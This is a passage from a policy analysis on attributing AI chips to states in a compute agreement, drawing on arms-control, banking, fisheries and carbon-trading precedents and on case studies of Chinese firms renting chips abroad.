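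Every quarter, each state had to report where its tanks, armored combat vehicles and artillery were. Each host had to report how many of these weapons on its territory were its own and how many belonged to each other state. Both reports referred to the same day, such as 1 January, and were due by the end of that month. The American and German figures for American tanks in Germany could therefore be compared directly. The agreement also had rules for short stays. Weapons in transit did not count against the territorial ceilings of the states they crossed if they stayed no more than 21 days in any one state and 42 days in all. A host could also exceed its ceiling temporarily for exercises and deployments, in most cases by up to 153 tanks. A compute agreement might need similar rules for a customer who rents a large number of chips for a week.

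None of this took effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's record of the *Agreement on Adaptation* shows that only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia deposited ratifications. NATO members held back mainly because Russia still had troops in Georgia and Moldova. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia complained about the delay, then suspended the original treaty in 2007 and stopped reporting under it. Russia announced its withdrawal in 2023, and the United States suspended its obligations from 7 December of that year (Sullivan, 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*).

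The dispute was about troops and alliances, so it is not evidence against the counting rules. But because of it, nobody found out how well the quarterly reports of owners and hosts would have agreed. The comparison with chips is also imperfect. An army normally owns the tanks it uses, so the national ceiling did not have to distinguish the owner from the user, but a rule for cloud computing does.

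Banking statistics are a closer match in this respect, because someone other than the bank uses the money it lends. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, publishes two main sets of international banking statistics. The locational statistics group loans and other claims by the country of the banking office that holds them, and the consolidated statistics group them by the country of the bank's headquarters. If the London branch of a French bank lends to a Brazilian company, the loan is counted under the United Kingdom in the locational statistics and under France in the consolidated ones. Both sets also record the borrower's country. The banking office corresponds to the data center, the bank to the chip's owner, and the borrower to the customer.

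Economists regularly use both sets, the locational figures to follow money across borders and the consolidated figures to judge how exposed a country's banks are to trouble elsewhere. A loan from the London branch to its head office in Paris crosses a border, so the locational statistics include it, but the consolidated statistics leave it out because the bank has only lent to itself. Cloud companies may likewise have one subsidiary rent chips to another, and the parties to an agreement would have to decide whether that counts as a rental. However, no country has to keep its banking total below a ceiling, so there is less reason to falsify the banking figures than there would be to falsify chip figures under a limit on AI chips.

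Atlantic tuna fishing does have limits, and its rule for hired vessels assigns the catch to the user's state. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch quotas for states. When a company charters, or hires, a fishing vessel that flies another state's flag, the catch could count for either state, because the flag state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over the vessel on the high seas. ICCAT (2013) decided in Recommendation 13-14 that the catch counts against the chartering state's quota.

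The flag state must consent to the charter, and both states must make sure that the vessel follows ICCAT's rules. At the start, the chartering state sends ICCAT the names of the vessel and its owner, the quota and the length of the charter, and the flag state separately confirms its consent. Both states also tell ICCAT when the charter ends. ICCAT passes the information on to all its members. Under an equivalent rule for large chip rentals, the customer state and the host state would each send a notice when the lease is signed, so officials would have two records of it before comparing any totals.

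ICCAT limits the catch rather than the number of vessels, which is like counting chip-hours rather than chips. The chartering state reports the catch that counts against its own quota, so it has a reason to underreport. As a check, observers must cover at least 10 percent of the fishing effort, and the vessel must normally unload in the chartering state's ports or under its supervision. Chips produce no physical output that could be weighed at unloading, so the provider's bills are probably the best substitute.

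The recommendation bars a chartered vessel from using the flag state's quota only "to the extent possible", so a vessel might fish for both states during one charter. Someone would then have to decide which fish counted against which quota. Cloud providers would face this problem constantly, because they often use part of a data center themselves and rent out the rest. ICCAT flatly forbids a vessel to fish under two charters at once, but a similar ban would be impractical for chips that several customers share.

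The charter rule replaced an earlier one from 2002, and states have written parts of it into their own law. UK fishing rules headed *Common Control Measures* require a fisheries administration to notify ICCAT when it consents to a charter and when the charter ends. ICCAT also receives a summary of all charters every year and reviews whether its members have complied. This is evidence that states will accept user-based counting when they want to hire out equipment without giving up their own quota, but weaker evidence that the reported catches are accurate.

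### One column or two

The simplest agreement would assign each chip to the state where it is located, regardless of who uses it. Officials would need only the host inventory, which inspectors could check even if cloud companies refused to cooperate. Companies would not have to reveal their customers' identities, which providers and customers often regard as trade secrets. Each chip would count once, so there would be no competing figures to dispute. A rule that is easy to verify may be more useful than a fairer one that can't be checked, especially in a first agreement between governments that distrust each other.

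Location is also enough for some purposes. Under a ban on all training runs above a certain size, the user's nationality matters only after inspectors have found a violation. Location is likewise enough for a treaty that limits the number of chips in a particular region, for instance because the parties fear a host government might seize them.

Counting chips by location is poorly suited to a ceiling on each state's AI capability because it misses chips that the state's firms rent abroad. In the example, B's total by location is 200,000, and it would stay the same if B's firms rented another 100,000 chips abroad. Counting by user alone would include those chips, but inspectors could not confirm B's declared total of 275,000 by visiting every data center in B. They would find only 200,000 chips and would have to know where the other 75,000 were.

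Declaring location and user in separate columns makes both checks possible. B would report 200,000 chips on its territory and 275,000 in use by its firms, including 45,000 in A and 30,000 in C. A and C could confirm that they host at least that many chips, and the providers could confirm who the customers are. The two columns would also show how much of B's computing power depends on other states. In a serious dispute, A and C could cut off B's access to the 75,000 chips they host, leaving B with the 200,000 at home.

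The extra column makes the agreement depend on the rental records of private companies, most of them American, and gives the parties another number to dispute. A careless reader may also add the columns together. Still, the adapted treaty on armed forces, the banking statistics and the tuna rules all link more than one state to the same tank, loan or vessel without adding the totals. The compute agreement has to state which ceiling applies to which column.

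A total by owner is less necessary. Ownership is easy to change on paper, and a company that rents chips for five years has much the same use of them as one that bought them. Owners do matter if a government might order its companies to evict foreign customers. Unless A stopped them, C's firms could evict customers in A and use the 60,000 chips there themselves. It would be sensible to name the owner and the provider on each line, so that anyone who needs a total by owner can calculate it. Some legislators already combine ownership with location. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes an EU measure, the Cloud and AI Development Act, with four tiers that set different standards for European ownership and for local hosting.

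The kinds of limit that states might agree on would need the following information.

| What the treaty limits | What states must declare |
|---|---|
| Chips on a state's territory | Location |
| Training runs above a certain size, wherever they take place | Location, and the user if there is a violation |
| Computing power available to a state's companies | User, with location so that others can check it |
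| Purchases or transfers of chips | Owner, with location before and after the transfer |
| Nothing yet, but states publish their totals | Location and user |

The case for two columns is strongest for the limit on computing power available to a state's companies, which is also the limit that cross-border rental most directly undermines. If providers refuse to share their records, states could begin by recording only location. They should then not present the totals as a measure of each state's AI capability, because the totals would be too low for states that rent heavily from abroad and too high for their hosts.

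## How double counting and gaps arise

A chip that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia can be counted twice or not at all, depending on what China and Malaysia declare, and either error puts the total off by one chip.

### The algebra

Let x(h,u) be the number of chips in state h that firms of state u use. For example, x(Malaysia, China) is the number of chips in Malaysia that Chinese firms use. Let i(h) be the number of idle chips in h. Each state s could then declare any of three totals:

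- The location total, L(s), is x(s,u) summed over all user states u, plus i(s).
- The user total, U(s), is x(h,s) summed over all host states h.
- The access count, A(s), is L(s) plus x(h,s) summed over every host state h other than s.

The access count is therefore everything on a state's territory plus everything its firms rent abroad. (Some firms own the chips they use abroad, but the arithmetic is the same.)

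Every chip stands in exactly one state, so the location totals add up to the world total, W. The access counts add up to more, because they contain all the location totals and each state then adds its firms' rentals abroad. If R stands for all cross-border rentals, meaning x(h,u) summed over every pair of different states, then

sum of all access counts = W + R

A chip that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia counts twice, once for Malaysia and once for China, while a chip that the firm uses in China counts only once.

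The opposite error occurs when host states leave out the chips that foreigners rent, on the grounds that these chips serve someone else, and customer states declare only the chips at home. Each state then declares x(s,s) + i(s), and

sum of all home counts = W − R

In the earlier three-state example, 95,000 of the 600,000 chips are rented across borders. The total is 695,000 if states declare access counts and 505,000 if they declare home counts. These totals differ by 190,000 chips, although every declaration is accurate.

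States that had not agreed on a method would probably use different ones, and the resulting errors can partly cancel. Suppose A and B declare by location and C declares by user. The declared total is 590,000 chips, less than 2 percent too low. But A and C both count the 20,000 chips that C's firms rent in A, and nobody counts the 30,000 that B's firms rent in C. A plausible world total is therefore weak evidence that the individual declarations are right.

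### Resellers, oversold capacity and idle chips

The notation x(h,u) assumes that each chip has one user, but with resellers, several companies can claim the same chip. Suppose a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia, keeps 200 for its own work and rents the other 800 to a Chinese firm. If Singapore declares 1,000 and China declares 800, their declarations total 1,800 for 1,000 chips. Malaysia's inventory also lists the 1,000 chips, so the sum of the three states' access counts is 2,800. In general, if a chip passes through k companies from k different foreign states and each state declares it, the sum of access counts includes it k + 1 times.

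The remedy is for each company to report what it rents from others minus what it sublets. Singapore would then declare 200 and China 800. This works for a chain of any length, because each company subtracts the amount that the next one adds.

A chain can also cause errors within one state's declaration. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan (around $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account, obtained through the intermediary Yunda Technology, to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. If Yunda and the university both reported the rental to the Chinese government, China's declaration would count it twice. If neither reported it, because Yunda saw itself as only a broker and the university saw its contract with Yunda as a domestic purchase, the declaration would omit it.

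Providers can also sell the same capacity twice. A provider with 1,000 chips might promise 700 to each of two customers, expecting that both will rarely need their full share at once. The customers would declare 1,400 chips between them. Chip-hours offer a simple check, because 1,000 chips cannot deliver more than 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the customers together report more than that, the provider has oversold its capacity or someone has made a mistake.

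Customer states may declare chips that do not exist yet. The Carnegie Endowment expects much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it in contracts of five to seven years. If a customer state counted such a contract from the day of signing, it could declare thousands of chips in a building still under construction, while the host state would rightly declare none. Customer states should start counting when the provider makes the chips available.

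Idle chips cause the reverse problem. They have a location but no user, so the user totals of all states add up to W minus the idle chips, or 590,000 in the three-state example. The total was also 590,000 when A and B declared by location and C by user, but for a different reason. If host states left out idle chips as well as those rented to foreigners, the home counts would fall from 505,000 to 495,000.

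### ChinaTalk's access count for China

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of China's compute, by Aqib Zakaria, is an example of an access count. Zakaria added the chips inside China to the chips abroad that Chinese firms can use.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Would another state declare it by location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | No |
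| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | No |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | No |
| Accessed remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Yes |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | About 1 million of it |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese production are based on company reports and sales data, much of it from Epoch AI. Zakaria is most confident in the figure for legal purchases, where the main uncertainty is how many A100s went to China before the US restricted them in October 2022. Huawei's chips make up about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese production.

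Zakaria used Monte Carlo simulations to estimate most of the smuggled chips and all of the remote access. He assigned probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain input, and a computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges (200,000 times for the smuggled chips) and added up the results. The middle result is the central estimate. For remote access, the inputs were possible sizes for known clusters, including those of Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and others in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. The biggest variable was the size of a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses through Oracle. Zakaria also included a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

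Some of the inputs for data centers outside Southeast Asia come from tender documents, in which institutions announce what they want to rent. Institutions don't always rent what they announce. Zhejiang Lab, for example, considered spending 184,000 yuan on AWS services but did not buy them, according to Tom's Hardware.

ChinaTalk's range for the total is probably wider than it needs to be. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four parts' low ends (1.75 million) and high ends (4.8 million). If the errors in the four parts are unrelated, all four are unlikely to be at their low ends or high ends together, so a 90 percent range for the total should be narrower.

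The first three parts, about 1.8 million H100e, are in China, so no other state would declare them by location, and China might not declare all of the smuggled chips. The remaining million are in Malaysia, the United States and other host states. If China declared all 2.8 million and these states declared everything on their territory, a world total would count that million twice.

ChinaTalk compares the 2.8 million with roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide and concludes that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's compute. This is a reasonable way to describe one state, but if every state calculated its share this way, the shares would add up to more than 100 percent.

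ChinaTalk also says that American customers could presumably use some of the compute that China can access remotely. "Access" can mean the chips that firms do rent or those that they could rent, and King's upper bound of about 9 million H100e covers what they could rent. If ten states each declared what their firms could rent, they might all declare the same 9 million. An access count should therefore include only chips that a customer has reserved.

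Chips abroad may be less useful to Chinese firms than the same number at home. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use them for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models, so latency evidently does not always prevent such training.

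Epoch AI's owner-based estimate of just over 5 percent is much lower than ChinaTalk's estimate of one-eighth, mostly because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch's estimate also covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures for legally acquired chips from these three makers add up to about 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 percent of 20 million. ChinaTalk took these figures largely from Epoch, so the similar result does not confirm either estimate.

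Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the smuggled compute at 660,000 H100e. Evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains pointed to about 530,000 H100e, and evidence from sellers in China pointed to about 700,000. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch treated the two figures as estimates of the same chips and blended them. Adding them would have counted the same chips twice and given a total of about 1.23 million. Host inventories and customer declarations of rented chips should likewise be treated as estimates of the same chips and not added together.

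### The demand-side estimate

A day after Zakaria's estimate, ChinaTalk published another by Nick Corvino, based on the work that China's AI systems do. He estimated that chatbots, business customers, recommendation algorithms, video generators and surveillance systems together need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Because chips that serve users are busy only part of the time, he assumed they are in use 55 percent of the time, which raises the total to 431,000 H100e.

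For training, he began with the chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised the figure by half, because he suspects Chinese labs of underreporting, and extended it to other labs and types of model. This gave about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, it provides 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e. The two groups of chips total at least roughly 558,000 H100e.

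Corvino then allowed for chips that are in transit, in reserve, between training runs or not yet fully online. He assumed that 20 percent of all China's AI chips are working at a given moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The match with Zakaria's total is striking, and the two did not share their numbers until both had finished. But the result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which comes from conversations and commonly proposed values. At 30 percent the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million. Corvino says both estimates may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

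The two totals may not measure the same thing. Corvino defines the 20 percent as a share of every chip China has ever purchased, and he calls the result China's chip stock. Zakaria's total includes a million H100e that China uses abroad but has not purchased. If Corvino's figure covers only purchased chips, it should be compared with the 1.8 million inside China, and the two no longer match. If it also covers rented chips, 20 percent may be too low for them, because a customer has less reason to pay for capacity it does not use.

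The agreement also doesn't show how the total is divided. If Chinese firms had 500,000 fewer H100e abroad and 500,000 more smuggled ones at home, Zakaria's total would be the same, but the overlap with host inventories would be about half as large. The comparison does support the rough scale. Zakaria's low end of 1.8 million is well above the 558,000 that Corvino considers the minimum for the work, so the two do not contradict each other. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million and warned that a single total is incomplete.

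### One rule, two columns or a paired entry

The easiest way to prevent double counting and gaps is for every state to declare compute by location, or for every state to declare it by user. One state departing from the shared rule is enough to bring both errors back.

If states instead declare location and user in two separate columns, officials can also check one column against the other:

sum of location totals = sum of user totals + idle chips

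In the three-state example, this is 600,000 = 590,000 + 10,000. Errors can still cancel here, so officials would also need the figures for each pair of host and customer, which are enough to calculate any state's access count.

Under a paired entry, the host state subtracts the chips that foreigners rent, and the customer state adds them:

adjusted total = location total − chips rented to foreigners + chips rented abroad

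The three states' adjusted totals are 35,000, 275,000 and 290,000, which add up to 600,000. Each equals the state's user total plus the idle chips on its territory. Unlike two columns, this method gives each state a single number, which suits a treaty with one ceiling per state. However, it requires both states to make their entries. If only the host does, the chips are left out of the total, and if only the customer state does, they are counted twice.

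### Corresponding adjustments under the Paris Agreement

Countries already use paired entries in carbon trading. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution. Article 6.2 lets one country pay for an emissions cut in another and count it toward its own target. If Switzerland buys credits from a cookstove project in Ghana, the cut also appears in Ghana's own figures, so without a correction both countries could count it.

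The correction is called a corresponding adjustment. The UN climate secretariat's *Article 6.2 Reference Manual* (UNFCCC, 2025) explains that the selling country adds the traded amount to its emissions balance and the buying country subtracts it. In the manual's worked example, a country emits 103,000 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2023, sells 550 kilotonnes of emissions cuts and uses 320 kilotonnes of purchased cuts. Its adjusted balance is 103,000 + 550 − 320 = 103,230 kilotonnes.

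The national emissions inventory does not change, because the adjustment goes into a separate balance. A compute agreement should likewise put the subtraction on a separate line, so that the host inventory still lists every chip in the building and inspectors can check it by counting them.

Timing is a weakness of the carbon rules. The seller makes its adjustment for the year the cut occurred and the buyer for the year it uses the cut, so the two entries for one trade may fall in different years. Countries with a single-year target can also choose between the actual amounts for that year and an average over the years so far. In the manual's example, the adjustment for 2030 is −120 kilotonnes with the actual amounts and +129 with the average. Timing is simpler for chips because a customer receives a chip-hour at the moment the provider delivers it, so both states can enter it in the same month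 if they use the same unit.

The secretariat's database is meant to compare the two sides of each trade. In another example from the manual, Party A reports transferring 5,000 tonnes to Party B, while B reports acquiring one batch of 5,000 and another of 1,000 from A. The database flags the 1,000 because A has not reported that transfer. If A had filed nothing, the result would be "not available", since there would be nothing to compare B's report with.

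The system has had a poor start. Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise?* (2026) describes the first reviews of the reports in which countries set out their trading plans. Twenty countries had submitted such reports, but only five reviews were public, and all five found that information was missing or inconsistent with the rules. The reviews took place in October 2024 and were supposed to be published about four weeks later, but they came out after seven months.

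Reviewers can recommend corrections but cannot enforce them, and they may not judge whether the information is credible. Countries can trade credits before a review, after a review has found problems, or before they have published anything about the project on the central platform. Switzerland and Ghana completed a trade of cookstove credits in July 2025. Information about the project was still available only on a Swiss website when Carbon Market Watch wrote its report in April 2026. The rules also let some countries delay reporting until their next biennial report, which can be up to two years away.

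Carbon Market Watch campaigns against weak carbon markets, so it has a reason to stress the failures, which some governments consider early problems that will pass. Most of the problems it describes are missing explanations, such as how a project avoids overstating its benefits, rather than amounts that failed to match. The reviews therefore show that reporting rules are weak without enforcement, but they hardly test whether the adding and subtracting works. However, *Article 6 after COP30*, an opinion article from Climate Tracker Caribbean, says the inconsistencies extended to basic interpretations of corresponding adjustments. A decision text from the COP30 climate summit (UNFCCC, 2025) restates that the secretariat is to report countries with persistent inconsistencies and those that do not respond, so a country that ignores the reviewers risks mainly bad publicity.

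A ceiling on compute would create different incentives from carbon trading. In carbon trading, the seller has a reason to leave out its adjustment, which moves it further from its target. If it does, both countries count the same emissions cut. Under a ceiling on compute, the host would be glad to subtract rented chips, but the customer state would be reluctant to add them, so the likely error is a gap in which neither state counts the chips.

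A compute agreement could prevent this by letting a host subtract chips from its total only after a customer state has accepted them in writing. A host near its ceiling would then have a strong reason to find out who its foreign customers were and to press their governments to declare the chips. It might also turn away customers whose governments refused. However, the chips would still count against the host if another government failed to reply, so hosts would probably demand a deadline for the reply and a way to challenge a refusal.

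## Deciding which state a customer belongs to

A host state has to know which state a customer belongs to before it can ask that state to accept rented chips. The name on the rental contract often doesn't show this. Companies open subsidiaries abroad to pay less tax, meet local rules or attract less attention, so a Chinese developer can rent servers in Malaysia through a company that is Malaysian on paper. A weak test of nationality would then move thousands of chips from China's total to Malaysia's.

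### Six tests

The billing address is the easiest test because it appears on every invoice, but large companies often pay through a regional office. Malay Mail's *As share price dives, electronics services provider NationGate denies involvement* (2025) reports that Nvidia disclosed that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of its billings in one quarter. A Singaporean minister then told parliament that under 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered there, according to the same article. A count by billing address would have made Singapore look like one of the world's largest users of AI chips. These figures are for sales, but cloud invoices can also go to a regional office.

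A company's place of incorporation is the state under whose law it exists. An extract from the company register proves it. The parent companies of Tencent and several other large Chinese internet companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so assigning customers by place of incorporation could give that territory a noticeable share of the world's AI compute, though it has hardly any data centers.

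Under the headquarters test, a customer belongs to the state from which its managers run the company. Officials would need to know where the executives work and where the board meets, since a registered address may be only a mailbox. The test fails for subsidiaries if officials apply it to the customer alone. A Chinese developer's Singaporean subsidiary may have managers working from a real office there and still rent every chip for its parent.

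This test assigns a customer to the state where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters. Consolidated accounts, which cover a parent and its subsidiaries together, often reveal the chain. Otherwise officials have to follow it through one company register after another, and some offshore registers do not show owners. The test can also seem unfair to a state with a strong laboratory under foreign ownership. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its chips would count for the United States because its parent, Alphabet, is American. This is probably the right result for a ceiling on AI capability, since Alphabet can decide how many chips the laboratory gets.

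A percentage test assigns a company to the state whose companies or citizens own at least a given share of it. In its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, BIS used a 50 percent threshold to extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to the foreign companies they own. The threshold is cumulative (Mondaq, *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule*, 2025), so two blacklisted owners with 30 and 20 percent meet it together.

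When ownership runs through a chain of companies, the result depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Malaysian firm. Multiplying the shares gives 36 percent, which is below the 50 percent threshold. But according to Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025), BIS adopted the US Treasury's method, which checks each link separately. Both links are above 50 percent, so the Malaysian firm would count as Chinese. The Treasury's method reflects control better, because whoever has a majority at every level can usually direct the company at the bottom.

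The evidence for a percentage test takes a lot of work to collect. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) describes suppliers' duty to find out who owns their customers and, if a blacklisted company is among the owners, how much it owns. The test also fails when nobody owns half, as with Tencent, whose largest shareholder, the Dutch investment company Prosus, has less than a quarter of the shares.

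The Affiliates Rule also had political consequences. China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, partly in response to the rule and partly because of US tariffs, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). BIS then suspended the rule for a year and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

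Actual control comes closest to what a ceiling is meant to limit, because it identifies who decides what the company does. It is also the hardest to prove, since officials might need shareholder agreements, board appointments, loan contracts and testimony about who instructs the engineers. The test can give the wrong answer when control is partial. For example, a bank that can veto a start-up's large purchases has some control over it, even though the bank doesn't train models.

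### The test in US export rules

US export controls use a test based on the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states this test most clearly. An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The exporter also needs one if the company is somewhere else but its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

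BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved it to a different part of the regulations and merged it into a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about whether BIS had also suspended the older requirement.

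For about a year, the status of a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary was in doubt. An exporter who believed that the license requirement had lapsed could treat the subsidiary as an ordinary Malaysian customer and ship chips to it without a license. BIS then issued guidance that the requirement had applied all along, which meant that exporters should treat the subsidiary as Chinese. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to check their customers' corporate structure and headquarters thoroughly.

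The effect of this year of doubt is uncertain. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, relays a Reuters report in which an unnamed supply-chain source said hundreds of thousands of chips had reached Chinese subsidiaries. Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. If the source is right, the chips may have gone through server makers or resellers that had no such letter.

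The guidance covered chips that a company acquires. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the position of a company that only rents them as "less settled", because BIS had once advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The November 2026 rule applies the same test to companies that rent and requires customer checks that cover indirect owners. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS wants to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

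BIS also says that the 2023 requirement already covered rentals if a Chinese company was the data center's main user, and it uses a 50 percent test to decide this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past rentals contestable. Whatever its legal merits, a main-user test would be a poor way to count chips. If Chinese firms used 60 percent of a data center and Japanese firms 40 percent, the test would count all of the chips as Chinese.

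The US wording covers companies that have either their headquarters or their ultimate parent in a listed country. To attribute customers to states, an agreement should use only the ultimate parent. Under both criteria, a Singaporean subsidiary with a Chinese parent is linked to both countries. This is harmless in an export rule, because either link is enough to require a license. But if every state used both criteria in its declaration, Singapore and China would both count the subsidiary's chips.

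### The servers in Malaysia

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a Chinese AI developer that had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. In the version Mint republished, four engineers flew in from Beijing that March, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including a model's parameters.

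The developer had used the same data center in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing the users of their chips more strictly. Late that year, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company because they thought it might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. The company register listed three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent.

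If each server held eight chips, as is common, the 300 servers held 2,400. A test based on incorporation would have assigned them to Singapore under the old arrangement and to Malaysia under the new one. The switch to a Malaysian company would also have removed them from the cross-border rentals, because a Malaysian company's use of chips in Malaysia requires no customer declaration. Malaysia's host inventory would be correct, but China's total would omit the 2,400 chips.

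The ultimate-parent test assigns them to China in both years, provided that officials can identify the parent behind the offshore holding company. The Malaysian register alone would not be enough, so officials would also need the holding company's records or evidence from the developer. The Chinese government is better placed than Malaysia's to demand the developer's evidence.

### Tencent and Megaspeed

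Tencent's reported rental of 15,000 B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100e, from a Japanese provider is simpler. Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen and no majority owner, so the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests both assign the chips to China. An incorporation test would assign them to the Cayman Islands if the parent company signed the contract, or to wherever the subsidiary is incorporated if a subsidiary signed it. A 50 percent test would not assign them to any state. The provider's nationality does not affect any of these results.

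Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, is much harder to assign to a state. NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links* cites the Singapore government's website for the company's former name, 7Road International. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays a New York Times investigation that traced Megaspeed to an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Nvidia denies that Megaspeed has ties to China.

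Accounts of who ran the company also differ. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026), drawing on the BBC, reports that a Chinese businesswoman was managing director from March to November 2023 and that a Singaporean man succeeded her. Shilov says she led the company in 2024. According to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*, a Turkish report, Megaspeed says she left its management in August 2025. She may have moved between posts, which an official applying the control test would have to establish.

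In November 2026, a Bloomberg opinion article also alleged that Megaspeed had rented computing capacity to Alibaba, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy*. Megaspeed called the article misleading and denied any illegal transfer of chips. By its own account, BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over the previous six months and found no evidence of violations. NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* notes that nobody has independently established the allegations of illegal transfers, and the criminal investigation in the United States is not a finding that they occurred.

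The table assumes that each invoice went to the company that signed the contract. The Megaspeed column covers only chips that Megaspeed uses itself.

| Test | Malaysian servers, 2024 | Malaysian servers, 2025 | Tencent's B200s | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Singapore | Malaysia | Depends on who signed | Singapore |
| Incorporation | Singapore | Malaysia | Cayman Islands, if the parent signed | Singapore |
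| Customer's headquarters | Singapore on paper | Malaysia on paper | China | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | China | China, if the offshore parent can be traced | China | Not established |
| 50 percent ownership | China | Probably China | No state | Not established |
| Actual control | China | China | China | Disputed |

The last column may not matter for most of Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed rents out computing power, so under user-based attribution the chips belong to its customers' states. Any chips it rented to Alibaba would count for China, and any it rented to a Japanese company would count for Japan, whether Megaspeed itself is Singaporean or Chinese. Investigators who want to know whether a company broke the law have to establish who owns and runs it, but officials counting chips can often skip that question and use the customer list.

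### Resellers, joint ventures, state funds and universities

The same reasoning applies to any reseller. The Wall Street Journal also described a fund that found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to lease to them from a Malaysian data center. A director at a Malaysian family office had invested $5 million in the fund and earns a return on the servers, but neither he nor the fund uses them. The servers should therefore be divided among the customers' states in proportion to the chip-hours each customer reserved.

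Percentage tests can miscount chips rented by joint ventures. Suppose a Chinese and a Malaysian company each own half of a venture that rents 4,000 chips. If the threshold is "50 percent or more", both states qualify and the chips are counted twice. If it is "more than 50 percent", neither state qualifies and the chips are not counted. When one partner has a majority, the venture's chips can count toward that partner's state. For an even split, it would be better to divide the chips in proportion to each partner's use, or equally if the partners cannot say how much each uses. Either way, the shares add up to 4,000.

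State funds often hold minority stakes, and a 15 percent stake in a foreign developer should not cause 15 percent of its chips to be attributed to the fund's state. The stake gives the fund a claim on profits but usually no power to decide what the developer trains. Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS treated a significant minority stake or a shared board member as a warning sign that suppliers had to investigate, not as an automatic restriction on the company. This is a sensible model for attribution. A minority stake would prompt officials to check for control, and they would attribute the chips to the fund's state only if they found it.

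However, an investment can come with a right to computing power. If a fund's 15 percent stake entitled companies in its home state to use 5,000 of the developer's chips, those companies would be the users of those chips.

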